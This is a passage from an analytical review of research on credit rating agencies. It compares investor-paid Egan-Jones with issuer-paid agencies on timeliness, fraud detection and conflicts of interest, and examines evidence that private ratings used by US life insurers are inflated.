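Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, extended the comparison to S&P and Fitch and to the end of 2007. To test whether Egan-Jones leads S&P, they predicted S&P's downgrades in a given month from S&P's own downgrades over the previous six months. They then checked whether adding Egan-Jones's downgrades over those six months improved the prediction by more than chance would explain, and repeated the test with the agencies swapped. If each agency's downgrades help to predict the other's, each leads the other.

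Up to June 2002, Egan-Jones led the issuer-paid agencies on downgrades, and they did not lead it. With the later years included, a downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the issuer-paid agencies more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by the issuer-paid agencies made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones still led on upgrades.

Issuers continued to pay Moody's, S&P and Fitch after 2002. Berwart and colleagues think the three agencies improved because the collapse of Enron and WorldCom had brought congressional hearings and the threat of tighter regulation. They cite Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that after 2002 the three agencies downgraded defaulting bonds sooner. An issuer-paid agency can apparently become faster without changing who pays it. Issuer fees might still have contributed to the earlier delays, if the agencies had faced few consequences for being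 late until Congress took an interest.

Berwart and colleagues also looked at outlooks and watch lists, which agencies use to signal that a rating may change. Few rules or contracts depend on these signals, so a negative one harms the client less than a downgrade does. Changes in the issuer-paid agencies' outlooks helped predict changes in Egan-Jones's ratings. This suggests that in some cases the issuer-paid agencies had probably noticed a company's trouble early but held back from changing its rating.

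An agency that changes its ratings first is not necessarily right. Chin points out that Egan-Jones could be making changes that are unnecessary or too large. Qin and Zhou did find that Egan-Jones reverses its changes more often than its rivals do. S&P might also follow Egan-Jones because investors start asking questions after a downgrade, in which case even a mistaken downgrade would appear to lead S&P's.

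Share prices provide some evidence that Egan-Jones's downgrades contained new information. Berwart and colleagues measured how far prices moved beyond what the general market would explain. Every agency's downgrades lowered share prices, but Egan-Jones's lowered them most. When one agency's downgrade followed another's, only Egan-Jones's still had a significant effect. Investors evidently believed that Egan-Jones had better information or judgment, though they could have been wrong.

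### Payment or official status

Until late 2007, Egan-Jones differed from Moody's in two obvious ways, either of which could have made it faster. Investors paid for its ratings, and it was not an NRSRO. Beaver and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to official status, since an agency whose downgrade can force insurers or funds to sell has reason to wait until it is sure.

Egan-Jones became an NRSRO on December 21, 2007, and continued to charge investors. *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) used this event to test whether official status or who pays better explains why Egan-Jones's ratings differed from Moody's. Egan-Jones should have become more like Moody's if official status makes an agency cautious, but the difference should have persisted if the payer matters more.

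Egan-Jones's ratings remained timelier and more symmetric than Moody's, meaning that the agency treated good and bad news more alike. Bruno and colleagues conclude that how an agency earns its money matters more than its official status.

Registration may not have changed much for Egan-Jones, which weakens the test. Chin notes that regulations and contracts still made little use of its ratings compared with S&P's, and an Egan-Jones representative told him the agency had not changed its process. An agency whose downgrades rarely force anyone to sell gains no new reason to be cautious when it registers. Bruno and colleagues' result shows that registration alone did not slow Egan-Jones down, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if thousands of funds and insurers depended on an investor-paid agency's ratings.

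Even if official status is irrelevant, the agencies differ in more than who pays them. Moody's and S&P also have far more staff, and the companies that hire them show them confidential documents.

### Frauds hidden from the public

Accounting fraud is a good test of whether those documents matter, because the published accounts are false. In *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection*, Huang, Kraft and Wang examined whether negative actions by S&P and Egan-Jones helped to predict fraud. S&P's negative actions include downgrades and warnings that a downgrade may follow. Huang and Wang describe the sample as 177 frauds from 1999 to 2018, all at companies that both agencies rated.

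For companies whose fraud later became public, S&P took its first negative action an average of 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did. S&P began downgrading these companies up to a year before the fraud became public, while Egan-Jones did not start until two quarters before.

Huang and colleagues also built a model that predicts fraud from accounting figures, share prices, short selling and other market data. It classified only 54% of companies correctly. Adding S&P's negative actions raised that share by 2.5%, and the model missed fewer frauds. Adding Egan-Jones's negative actions raised it by about 1%, but the model missed slightly more frauds. Even S&P's contribution was modest, and the model that included it still misclassified more than four companies in ten.

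Companies that falsify their accounts are often in financial trouble, so S&P might have downgraded them without suspecting fraud. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 259 lawsuits alleging false accounts, Huang and colleagues compared each company with an honest one in the same industry and in similar financial condition. S&P was still harsher on the fraudulent companies, including those that were financially healthy. Over the four quarters before the fraud became public, it lowered their ratings by an average of 0.63 of a notch, compared with 0.92 in the quarter when the news came out. But S&P had downgraded only 38% of them in the two years before the news.

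Confidential information is a plausible reason for S&P's lead. A company typically gives its rating analysts three to five years of profit and cash flow forecasts under a nondisclosure agreement, and may also show them its loan agreements and acquisition plans. The analysts visit its sites when they first rate it and at each annual review, and often question the chief executive or finance chief in person. They can notice that a forecast doesn't fit a loan agreement, or that the finance chief can't explain it, even though executives are unlikely to admit fraud.

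Egan-Jones works from public information, partly by choice. Chin reports that it told the SEC it would not use confidential information in a rating until that information became public. It also had five credit analysts, while S&P had nearly 1,700 analysts and supervisors. S&P may therefore have acted sooner on fraud partly because it had more people reading the accounts. Huang and colleagues found that S&P acted sooner when the fraud involved items its analysts routinely examine, such as long-term assets and debts. This is consistent with either explanation, access to confidential information or a larger staff.

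S&P became better at detecting fraud after the 2008 crisis, and Egan-Jones did not. Huang and Wang attribute this to the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to sue agencies over misleading ratings. If they are right, S&P had not been making full use of its access to companies before then. A client relationship can give analysts better information about a company but also make them less willing to act on that information.

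### Why payment and access are hard to separate

The results on default and fraud may differ because the two kinds of failure require different things of an agency. When a company is in ordinary decline, its reported profits and share price fall, and an agency needs to react to this public information. Egan-Jones seems to have done so sooner than its issuer-paid rivals, at least until 2002. A fraudulent company hides the facts that matter, so an agency with access to confidential information has an advantage even if it is slower or more reluctant to act.

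Researchers would like to see what happens when the payer changes and access stays the same. But the two usually come together.

| Who pays | With confidential information | With public information only |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | S&P, Moody's, Fitch | Few or no agencies |
| Investors | Few or no agencies | Egan-Jones |

Suppose confidential access raises an agency's accuracy ratio by six percentage points and payment by issuers lowers it by six. S&P and Egan-Jones would score the same, and a researcher might conclude that issuer payment has no effect. If access added eight points instead, S&P would score two points higher, and issuer payment would seem to make ratings more accurate. The same problem affects comparisons of S&P's ratings before and after it switched to issuer fees in 1974 because, as Bonsall argued, its analysts probably learned more from companies once those companies were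 paying for their ratings.

A change in disclosure rules helps separate the effect of access from the effect of who pays. In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bars companies from giving important information only to selected outsiders, such as stock analysts. Rating agencies were exempt, so their access became more exclusive while their fees stayed the same. Berwart and colleagues describe a study by Jorion, Liu and Shi, who found that share prices then reacted more strongly to both upgrades and downgrades by the three large agencies. This suggests that access makes ratings more informative. However, the study's later period, which ended in December 2002, included the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when investors may have reacted more strongly to any news about a company's debts. One could check this by testing whether reactions to rating changes by Egan-Jones, which had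 no such access, also grew.

The reverse experiment is less useful. Ederington, Goh and colleagues note in *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* that the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the agencies' exemption in 2010. But a representative of one of the three large agencies told Chin that it still legally received confidential information. Law firms' reports cite the agencies' confidentiality agreements as one reason. The act also made agencies easier to sue, so a change in their ratings after 2010 could not be attributed only to a change in their access to confidential information.

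Chin also compared the agencies using the quality of companies' published accounts. If S&P's confidential information makes up for poor accounts, poor accounts should harm its ratings less than Egan-Jones's. In most of his tests, they harmed both agencies' ratings about equally. They harmed Egan-Jones's more mainly among companies close to default, where S&P had the most reason to use everything it knew. Both agencies also tended to downgrade companies that had to correct their accounts for the worse, so S&P had not detected all of the errors, despite its access.

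Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to give certain confidential information to all rating agencies under controlled conditions. Their aim is to catch more fraud, but this would also fill the empty investor-paid cell in the table. If Egan-Jones then detected fraud as early as S&P, access to that information would explain most of S&P's present lead. If Egan-Jones still detected it months later, S&P's larger staff would be the more likely reason.

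## Bias in investor-paid ratings

Investors can benefit from an inaccurate rating, even though they lose money when a borrower they trusted defaults. Studies that use Egan-Jones as a benchmark for S&P or Moody's rely on the argument that this risk of loss gives an investor-paid agency a strong incentive to be accurate.

Investors who own a bond want it rated highly, but short sellers, who borrow a bond and sell it hoping to buy it back at a lower price, gain from a lower rating. Investors' positions can therefore bias a rating in either direction.

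Investors whose capital requirements depend on ratings may want a generous rating for a high-yielding bond, even if they know exactly how risky it is. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, argues that an agency that inflates ratings for these investors has a conflict of interest with the regulator.

### Clients' holdings and what analysts know

Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2020), in *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, ran an experiment to test how a client's holdings affect ratings. They adapted a method that Jollineau and colleagues had used in 2014 to study remedies for rating failures. Graduate business students acted as analysts, and each rated two companies using output from a rating model, which put one company in investment grade and the other below it. Some students learned that an important client of their agency had invested in the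 companies, and others learned that the client had bet against them.

Students gave the companies higher ratings when the client had invested in them and lower ratings when it had bet against them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, the researchers' own summary, adds that the bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and so more likely to question a rating. The bias appeared for both the safer and the riskier company.

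The experiment isolates the effect of the client better than market data can, because the companies and the model's output stayed the same while the client's position changed. But students have no professional reputation to lose, and a real analyst might not know what clients own.

Egan-Jones told the SEC that it didn't know whether its subscribers were betting on or against particular securities. The SEC found that staff knew some clients' holdings, and that on at least three occasions someone had told Sean Egan, the agency's founder and primary analyst, about a client's position. The finding concerned the agency's false statements, so it doesn't establish that knowing clients' positions changed any rating.

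It was part of a wider case that Egan-Jones settled in January 2013. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), Egan-Jones claimed in a 2008 application that it had rated asset-backed securities and governments since 1995, but it had issued no such ratings before applying. The SEC also found that Egan-Jones had broken conflict-of-interest rules. Egan-Jones and its founder neither admitted nor denied the findings. They accepted a bar of at least 18 months on rating those two classes as an NRSRO, and in August 2026 the SEC declined the agency's application to register for them again. Egan-Jones kept its registration for corporate ratings, which researchers compare with S&P's.

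### Companies that many clients hold

*Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024), by Bonsall, Gillette, Pundrich and So, looks for this bias in Egan-Jones's ratings. The researchers measured clients' interest in a company by how many Egan-Jones clients had invested in it. When more clients had invested in a company, the agency rated it more optimistically and less accurately, and downgraded it later. The researchers conclude that Egan-Jones probably favoured these companies to protect its subscription revenue.

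Egan-Jones's general strictness can't explain the pattern. The result on accuracy is especially informative because companies with many institutional owners tend to be large and closely watched, so one would expect their ratings to be more accurate than average.

However, clients might hold these companies' securities because Egan-Jones rates them highly. Suppose the agency makes honest mistakes in both directions, and its subscribers buy mainly the bonds that it rates higher than other agencies do. Subscribers will then own many bonds that Egan-Jones has accidentally overrated and will later have to downgrade. This is the same kind of selection as rating shopping, except that the buyers do it. One way to separate the two explanations is to study investors who already owned a company's securities when they first subscribed. If Egan-Jones then became more optimistic about that company, its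 ratings could not have caused the purchase.

Bonsall and colleagues say that the optimistic ratings let institutional clients invest in riskier bonds with higher expected returns. The extra return compensates for the extra risk, but these bonds may still suit an insurer's managers, who can report better returns in ordinary years. If many of the bonds default, policyholders could bear part of the loss.

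### High yields and capital charges

US insurance rules show how much such a rating can be worth. The table gives the capital that insurers had to hold against corporate bonds when Fazeli wrote.

| NAIC category | Ratings | Capital per $100 of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA to A- | $0.40 |
| 2 | BBB+ to BBB- | $1.30 |
| 3 | BB+ to BB- | $4.60 |
| 4 | B+ to B- | $10 |
| 5 | CCC+ to CCC- | $23 |
| 6 | CC and below | $30 |

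An insurer needs $3.3 million less capital if $100 million of its bonds move from BB+ to BBB-. But one generous rating isn't always enough to move a bond up, because the insurer must use the lower of two ratings, or the second lowest of three or more. Suppose Moody's rates a bond Baa3, its equivalent of BBB-, and S&P rates it BB+. The bond falls into category 3. If Egan-Jones adds a BBB-, the second-lowest rating becomes BBB- and the bond moves up to category 2. If Moody's and S&P had both rated the bond at the BB+ level, even an AAA from Egan-Jones would have changed nothing. Bonds on which the larger agencies disagree are therefore the best place to look for generous ratings that reduce an insurer's required capital.

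Fazeli asked more broadly whether Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields. He used ratings from the third quarter of 2013 to the third quarter of 2015. Within each NAIC category, he divided the bonds into four groups by yield spread, the extra yield over a US government bond of the same maturity. He included only public companies, to limit the advantage that Moody's gets from confidential information.

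His main test covers 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave soon after the bonds were issued, all in categories 1 to 3. After allowing for the companies' finances and the bonds' terms, the odds of a better category were about 2.8 times as high for the highest-yielding group as for the lowest. An honest agency should tend to do the opposite, since investors demand high yields from borrowers they consider risky. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about one (no difference) to eight. Moody's ratings had no significant link with yield in a similar test, and chance would produce a difference this large between the two agencies only about one time in 27.

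Part of the link may come from how Fazeli grouped the bonds. He ranked yields within each category, but his regression doesn't hold the category constant. Two equally risky bonds could both fall on the line between A- and BBB+. If other agencies rate one A-, it will be among the riskiest bonds in category 1 and yield more than most of them. If they rate the other BBB+, it will be among the safest in category 2 and yield less than most. Egan-Jones will often agree with the other agencies about both bonds, so it will appear to reward high yields even if it hasn't favoured anyone.

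The same problem would affect Moody's ratings, so the difference between the agencies is better evidence than the result for Egan-Jones alone. But in a larger sample of 12,496 ratings given after issue, also in categories 1 to 3, Fazeli found that Moody's was consistently stricter and that the two agencies' ratings did not differ significantly in how they varied with yield.

He also looked at bonds one notch below a better category, where a slightly better rating would save an insurer the most capital. Among bonds in category 2, those at BBB+ got better ratings from Egan-Jones than the rest, which is unsurprising because BBB+ is the best grade in that category. Among bonds in category 3, those at BB+ got worse ratings than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if Egan-Jones were helping insurers save capital. However, this result rests on only 27 issuers and could be due to chance.

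Fazeli's paper is therefore weak evidence of bias. Bonsall and colleagues' study is stronger evidence because it measures how many clients had a stake in each company, instead of inferring what clients wanted from the yield.

### How a biased benchmark misleads

If S&P and Egan-Jones are equally strict and well informed, and make no mistakes, the gap between their ratings is S&P's softening minus Egan-Jones's. The table shows four cases, in notches.

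| S&P's softening | Egan-Jones's softening | S&P minus Egan-Jones | What a researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | S&P inflates by one notch, which is correct |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody inflates |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | S&P inflates by one notch |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | S&P is unusually strict |

In the second row, Egan-Jones rates the bond too high to please clients who own it, which completely hides S&P's inflation. In the third, Egan-Jones rates the bond too low to please clients who have bet against it, so S&P appears to have inflated its rating when it hasn't. Qin and Zhou found that S&P was stricter than Egan-Jones, but S&P could still be inflating its ratings if Egan-Jones is inflating its own by more.

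Many studies test which companies S&P favours. Their results wouldn't change if Egan-Jones rated every company too generously by the same amount, but they would if it favoured the same companies as S&P. Suppose S&P adds a notch for companies that sell many bonds, because they pay it more, and Egan-Jones also adds a notch for them, because more of its subscribers own their bonds. The gap between the two agencies' ratings is then zero for these companies, as it is for all others, so the comparison doesn't show that S&P favours them.

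Egan-Jones's clients probably own many bonds from frequent issuers, because there are more of them. If so, Badoer and colleagues may have underestimated how much S&P favours its good customers. Pressure from clients is unlikely to explain their finding that companies defaulted more often when Egan-Jones rated them lower than S&P did. If Egan-Jones had marked those companies down only to please clients who were betting against them, the companies would probably not have defaulted more often unless the clients were right about them.

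### From subscriptions to private ratings

Egan-Jones has also changed its business and now rates many private debt deals, loans and bonds that a borrower places directly with a few investors instead of selling them publicly. Egan-Jones' *Things to Know* counts 2,900 such deals for 2023. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reports more than 3,000 for 2024, rated by about 20 analysts, and Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports over 3,200 for 2025, rated by about 25. In 2024 that was roughly 150 deals per analyst, or three a week.

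An investor or borrower orders a private rating for a particular deal, and Egan-Jones typically gives the result only to that client. According to the SEC (2026), Egan-Jones bases these ratings on information from a third party, whereas its traditional ratings relied on public sources.

The payers listed in Egan-Jones' *Form NRSRO Exhibit #6*, an SEC filing, include issuers, underwriters (the banks that arrange a sale of bonds), borrowers, parties that may own the rated investment, and subscribers. In *Exhibit #7*, the agency adds that investors and asset managers often pay for private ratings, and acknowledges that many clients have "an economic interest in achieving a particular rating level."

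Egan-Jones (2026) said in a press release that investors "primarily" pay for its ratings and that this assures its independence. The public filings don't show how much investors and issuers each pay, so outsiders can't check the first claim. The SEC's *Application for Registration as a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)* lets agencies keep their revenue figures and lists of largest customers confidential.

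Even if the claim is true, an investor who orders a private rating is in a different position from a subscriber. Subscribers get ratings of thousands of companies, and may want early warnings about some of them. An insurer that orders a rating for one deal usually wants that rating to be high. Like an issuer, it chooses the agency, knows the result before most others do, and can take its next deal to another agency.

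The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes a case of this kind. In July 2019 a client complained that Egan-Jones was late with a rating for a real estate deal and threatened to stop doing business with the agency. Egan told a colleague he was worried about losing an important client, then phoned the client and promised a rating that day. One member of the rating committee abstained because she lacked information she considered essential. Another analyst took her place, and the committee approved a BBB+ within the hour.

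The client objected but sent no evidence. Egan told the analyst on the deal to develop a new rating tool in light of the client's concerns. The analyst again proposed BBB+, but a new committee of Egan and one other analyst used the tool to raise the rating to A-. For an insurer, that notch would have moved the deal from category 2 to category 1. The order doesn't identify the client, even as an investor or a borrower.

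After a client threatened to leave, Egan-Jones published a higher rating than its own analyst had twice recommended, which comes close to the definition of inflation. Egan-Jones and its founder settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. One case can't show how common such favours are.

A small agency is especially exposed to this pressure. SEC rules forbid an NRSRO to issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The same order found that one client had supplied 13.9% of Egan-Jones's revenue in 2017. The agency put the excess over 10% at $538,000, which implies total revenue of about $14 million and a limit of about $1.4 million per client. In late 2025 an insurance company asked for so many ratings that Egan-Jones expected to pass the limit again. The agency requested an exemption, which the SEC refused in March 2026,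 partly because outsiders can't scrutinise private ratings.

Researchers who treat Egan-Jones as a single investor-paid agency are therefore combining at least three periods.

| Period | Who paid Egan-Jones | Use of its ratings in regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to December 2007 | Subscribers | None as an NRSRO |
| From December 2007 | Subscribers | Possible, but limited at first |
| By 2017 | Subscribers and clients who ordered ratings | Insurers could use them to set capital |

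The studies by Beaver and colleagues and by Berwart and colleagues found that Egan-Jones often downgraded companies before its rivals did, but they use data from no later than 2007. In those years, Egan-Jones had little to offer clients who wanted relief from regulation, so it was probably a better benchmark then than later. The fraud study by Huang and colleagues covers all three periods, from 1999 to 2018. If Egan-Jones became less willing to upset clients over that time, S&P's growing lead in detecting fraud could partly reflect a change at Egan-Jones. Researchers could check this by comparing how quickly Egan-Jones acted on companies that many of its clients held and on companies that few held, before and after it expanded into private ratings.

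## Private ratings and the insurers that use them

Egan-Jones now sells private ratings, a fast-growing market. Private ratings, or private letter ratings, are sent to the client and a limited set of investors. American life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, about 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The three large agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use.

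Sources disagree about who pays for these ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) describes them as "disclosed only to the paying investor". *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the agency issues them to the borrower or to a small group of investors. KBRA's standard disclosure, printed at the end of a paper by three of its executives (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026), lists "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities" as payers. The insurers in that list are probably companies that guarantee bonds, not life insurers that buy them. Egan-Jones says that investors pay for most of its ratings, so who pays may differ by agency.

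### What a high rating saves an insurer

About 80% of the fixed-income securities that US insurers hold can get their regulatory grade automatically from an agency's rating, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). A private rating counts as much as a published one. In 2021 the NAIC replaced the six broad categories that set insurers' capital charges with twenty narrower ones. The table shows the capital required for $100 million of bonds.

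| Rating | Just before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | About $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Under the old rules, an insurer gained nothing if an agency raised a bond from BB- to BB+, but under the new rules it needs $2.9 million less capital. The NAIC wanted to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds in each broad category, but the reform also meant that almost every one-notch upgrade reduces the capital an insurer needs.

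Insurers whose capital charges rose more under a 2021 reform also increased their use of private ratings more. This suggests that protecting confidential information, the reason insurers give for using private ratings, is not the only one. Gschossmann and colleagues measured each insurer's exposure by applying the new charges to its portfolio at the end of 2020, then compared insurers before and after the reform. An insurer one standard deviation more exposed raised the privately rated share of its bonds by an extra 0.77 of a percentage point, when the average share had been only 1.57%. The response was strongest among insurers with the least spare capital.

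Drexler and Polacek ran a similar test with portfolios from 2017 and also found that the more exposed large insurers turned to private ratings. But in their data the effect appears in 2018 and is gone by 2025, while Gschossmann and colleagues see it begin around the reform and grow until the end of 2024. Drexler and Polacek believe insurers knew the new charges by 2017. If so, the portfolios of 2020 already reflected some of the response.

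An insurer short of capital might want these bonds even if the ratings were accurate, because many pay extra yield for being hard to sell and so bring in more income per dollar of capital. But Gschossmann and colleagues found that the exposed insurers had bought bonds with private ratings, including some that were publicly issued, and had not moved into private placements (bonds sold directly to a few investors) with published ratings. Something about the private rating itself therefore seems to have attracted them.

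### The regulators' 109 securities

Analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office grade some securities directly. In 2024 another NAIC team looked at 109 securities that had received a private rating after the office graded them. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings were higher in nearly every case, by 2.74 notches on average. Seventeen securities moved from speculative to investment grade. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) quotes the team's warning that using such ratings unadjusted could "potentially lead to the undercapitalization of insurance companies".

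Both ratings concerned the same security, but an insurer that already has a grade from the regulators' office has little reason to seek a private rating unless it expects a better one. Suppose the office and a private agency are both right on average, but each independently rates securities 1.4 notches too high half the time and 1.4 notches too low the other half. The private rating will be 2.8 notches higher for a quarter of securities, 2.8 notches lower for another quarter, and the same for the rest. If insurers switch only when the private rating is higher, the switched securities will show an average gap of 2.8 notches, even though neither the office nor the agency favoured anyone.

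That is almost exactly the gap the NAIC found, and it would also explain why nearly all the differences went one way. It explains the results by agency size less well. Private ratings from small agencies were 3.01 notches above the office's grades, while those from large agencies were 1.9 notches above. Selection alone would produce similar gaps for both groups unless the small agencies' ratings were more erratic. Either leniency or erratic ratings would help an insurer looking for a high grade.

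KBRA objected that the NAIC had studied only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. The real weakness is that the sample was not random. If the gap had a standard deviation of two notches, a random sample of 109 would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 of a notch.

On May 15, 2025, the NAIC removed the study from its website "to undergo further editorial work" and said it was considering how readers could misconstrue what it published. It didn't say the figures were wrong. A year later, it had not published a new version. Fitch, which competes with KBRA, had meanwhile used the study in its own warning about private ratings, and KBRA accused Fitch of trying to win market share. Both agencies had a commercial interest in how people read those 109 cases.

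### Two bonds from the same company

Gschossmann and colleagues had far more data, on about 285,000 bonds that 772 life insurers held between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. Across the whole market, privately rated bonds had capital charges 0.85 percentage points higher than other bonds, because riskier companies tend to issue them. But when the same company had both kinds of bonds outstanding at the same year-end, the privately rated bond had a charge 1.94 percentage points lower, after allowing for features such as maturity and collateral. An insurer holding $100 million of bonds would need $1.94 million less capital with a charge that much lower.

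An average this large must come mostly from companies whose published ratings are speculative, because raising a safer company's bond all the way from BBB to AAA saves only about 1.3 points.

Two bonds from one company can deserve different ratings, for instance if one is backed by better collateral. Bonds with collateral make up 42% of privately rated bonds by value and 25% of publicly rated ones. The researchers controlled for whether a bond had collateral, but not for the quality of that collateral.

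The researchers used yields to check whether the privately rated bonds were safer. If they were, investors should have accepted a lower yield on them than on the same company's other bonds. The privately rated bonds yielded 0.35 percentage points less, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers took this as support for rating inflation. But the margin of error runs from about 0.96 points less to 0.26 points more. BBB bonds yielded about 0.9 points less than BB bonds in 2023 and 2024, so the test can't rule out that the privately rated bonds were safer by almost a full rating category.

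Gschossmann and colleagues also followed individual bonds that gained or lost a private rating, and found that a bond's charge was 1.76 points lower while it was privately rated. This test compares each bond with itself, but like the study of 109 securities, it depends on which bonds switch. Only about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds move to a private rating in a given year, so those that do are unusual.

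More bonds go the other way, with about 6% of privately rated bonds losing that status by the next year-end. Some may lose it because of missing paperwork. Since 2022 insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating, and a bond without one can be graded by default as equivalent to CCC, with a charge of 23.8%. The NAIC noted in 2025 that a very large number of private ratings had lacked a report at the previous year-end. If one in thirteen of the bonds in the test had switched from BBB to that grade, this alone would produce a difference of 1.7 points. Repeating the test without the end of 2024, when regulators first enforced the rule, would show whether missing reports affect the result.

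### Later losses and defaults

If a private BBB means the same as a published BBB, bonds with the two ratings should suffer losses equally often. *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, tests this by counting impairments in insurers' annual filings since 2018. Insurers record these write-downs when they no longer expect to recover what a bond cost them. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, The Royal Gazette reports, although the rate was below 1%. The researchers equate this difference with private ratings that are two to three notches too high.

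They also found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often. Bonds that go bad more often should normally have more downgrades, so the agencies seem to have been slow to downgrade these bonds as well as generous in their initial ratings. An insurer gains from this too, since a downgrade would force it to find more capital.

Drexler and Polacek, both at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, counted defaults among bonds that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024.

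| Rating when bought | Private ratings: share that defaulted | Published ratings: share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.88% (34 bonds) | 0.17% (53 bonds) |
| Speculative grade | 1.32% (30 bonds) | 1.65% (119 bonds) |

Speculative bonds defaulted almost ten times as often as investment-grade bonds when ratings were published, but only one and a half times as often when ratings were private. This suggests that in private ratings, agencies were much more lenient with some weak borrowers than with others, or made more mistakes, since uniform leniency wouldn't make ratings so much worse at separating riskier bonds from safer ones.

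After controlling for the bonds' other features, Drexler and Polacek estimate that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. They equate this with one notch of inflation, because the three-year default rate for S&P ratings rises from 0.51% at BBB to 1.17% at BBB-. In the better-rated half of the bonds, split at BBB+, the difference was 1.3 points and more clearly significant, which they describe as three notches of inflation among investment-grade bonds. They found no difference in the riskier half.

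The main contribution of this research is to separate the risk of default from the difficulty of selling a bond. Buyers demand extra yield for a bond they might struggle to sell, and ratings don't cover that risk. Privately rated bonds yielded 126 basis points more than publicly rated ones with the same rating, slightly more than the 120-point gap between A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart. A researcher who attributed the whole difference to default risk would conclude that private ratings are three notches too high.

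To measure it, Drexler and Polacek estimated how much a bond's price fell, expressed as extra yield, when an insurer sold other investors a larger share of insurers' total holdings of that issue. If the insurer sold the whole amount, the effect was 36 basis points greater for privately rated bonds. Another 11 points came from a wider gap between the original yield and the yield on resale, though this part could be due to chance. Their figures divide the extra yield roughly as follows.

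| Source of the extra yield | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Higher risk of default, worth about one notch | 57 |
| Greater difficulty of selling | 47 |
| Unexplained | 22 |
| Total | 126 |

Gschossmann and colleagues found that privately rated bonds yielded 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade. The same caution applies here, because part of that difference probably compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

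### KBRA's objections

Cox and two other KBRA executives replied to the Columbia paper in June 2026. KBRA earns money from private ratings, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the executives make several specific objections that readers can check against the other two papers.

They point out that an impairment is an accounting entry, not a default, and that the Columbia researchers counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. Drexler and Polacek counted defaults and also found that privately rated bonds did worse. Their measure also has a flaw. They treat a bond as in default when an insurer reports it in the regulators' lowest category, which covers ratings of CC and below. For a privately rated bond, that rating may come from the agency whose leniency is in question. If the agency is slow to downgrade, the bond may default without being counted.

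According to Cox and colleagues, the Columbia results are strongest among speculative bonds, where Drexler and Polacek found nothing. This could be partly because an insurer might write down a speculative bond that its agency still rates B, and only the Columbia researchers would count it.

Cox and colleagues also object that the Columbia researchers inferred the two-notch difference from impairment rates rather than observing it. Gschossmann and colleagues do observe the grades, and their comparison within companies finds a difference in the same direction. But KBRA is right that the conversion into notches is fragile. In the S&P figures that Drexler and Polacek use, the default rate more than doubles over one notch, from BBB to BBB-, but takes three notches, from A+ to BBB+, to rise by about as much. "Twice as likely" could therefore mean a difference of one notch or three, depending on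 the bond.

The reply argues less convincingly that the evidence mainly concerns speculative bonds, which make up about 10% of private ratings, and that the Columbia researchers wrongly extended it to the rest. Drexler and Polacek found their largest gap among the better-rated bonds. That finding rests on at most 34 defaults among privately rated bonds, and several of these could come from one failed company. The evidence is thin, but it contradicts the claim that there is none for the safer part of the market.

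Cox and colleagues argue that the sums are small. On the Columbia estimates, insurers would need about $4 billion more capital, roughly 0.5% of what the industry has. Gschossmann and colleagues put the saving at $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion, or about 1%, but they too apply an average to every privately rated bond. Industry totals also give little information about the insurers most at risk. At the end of 2024, six life insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds.

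The Columbia data don't name the agencies, which is the hardest objection to answer. Neither of the other two papers compares the agencies' records, so KBRA's private ratings could be sound while a rival's are not. The Columbia researchers tried to address this by comparing analysts' experience and education at different agencies. Cox and colleagues fairly reply that the large agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the financial crisis.

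As with published ratings, the gaps could come from favours to clients, from shopping among honest agencies, or from poor analysis. But together, the evidence on yields, grades and defaults makes it likely that private ratings have been too high on average, although it is much less certain by how much.

### Investors who already know the risk

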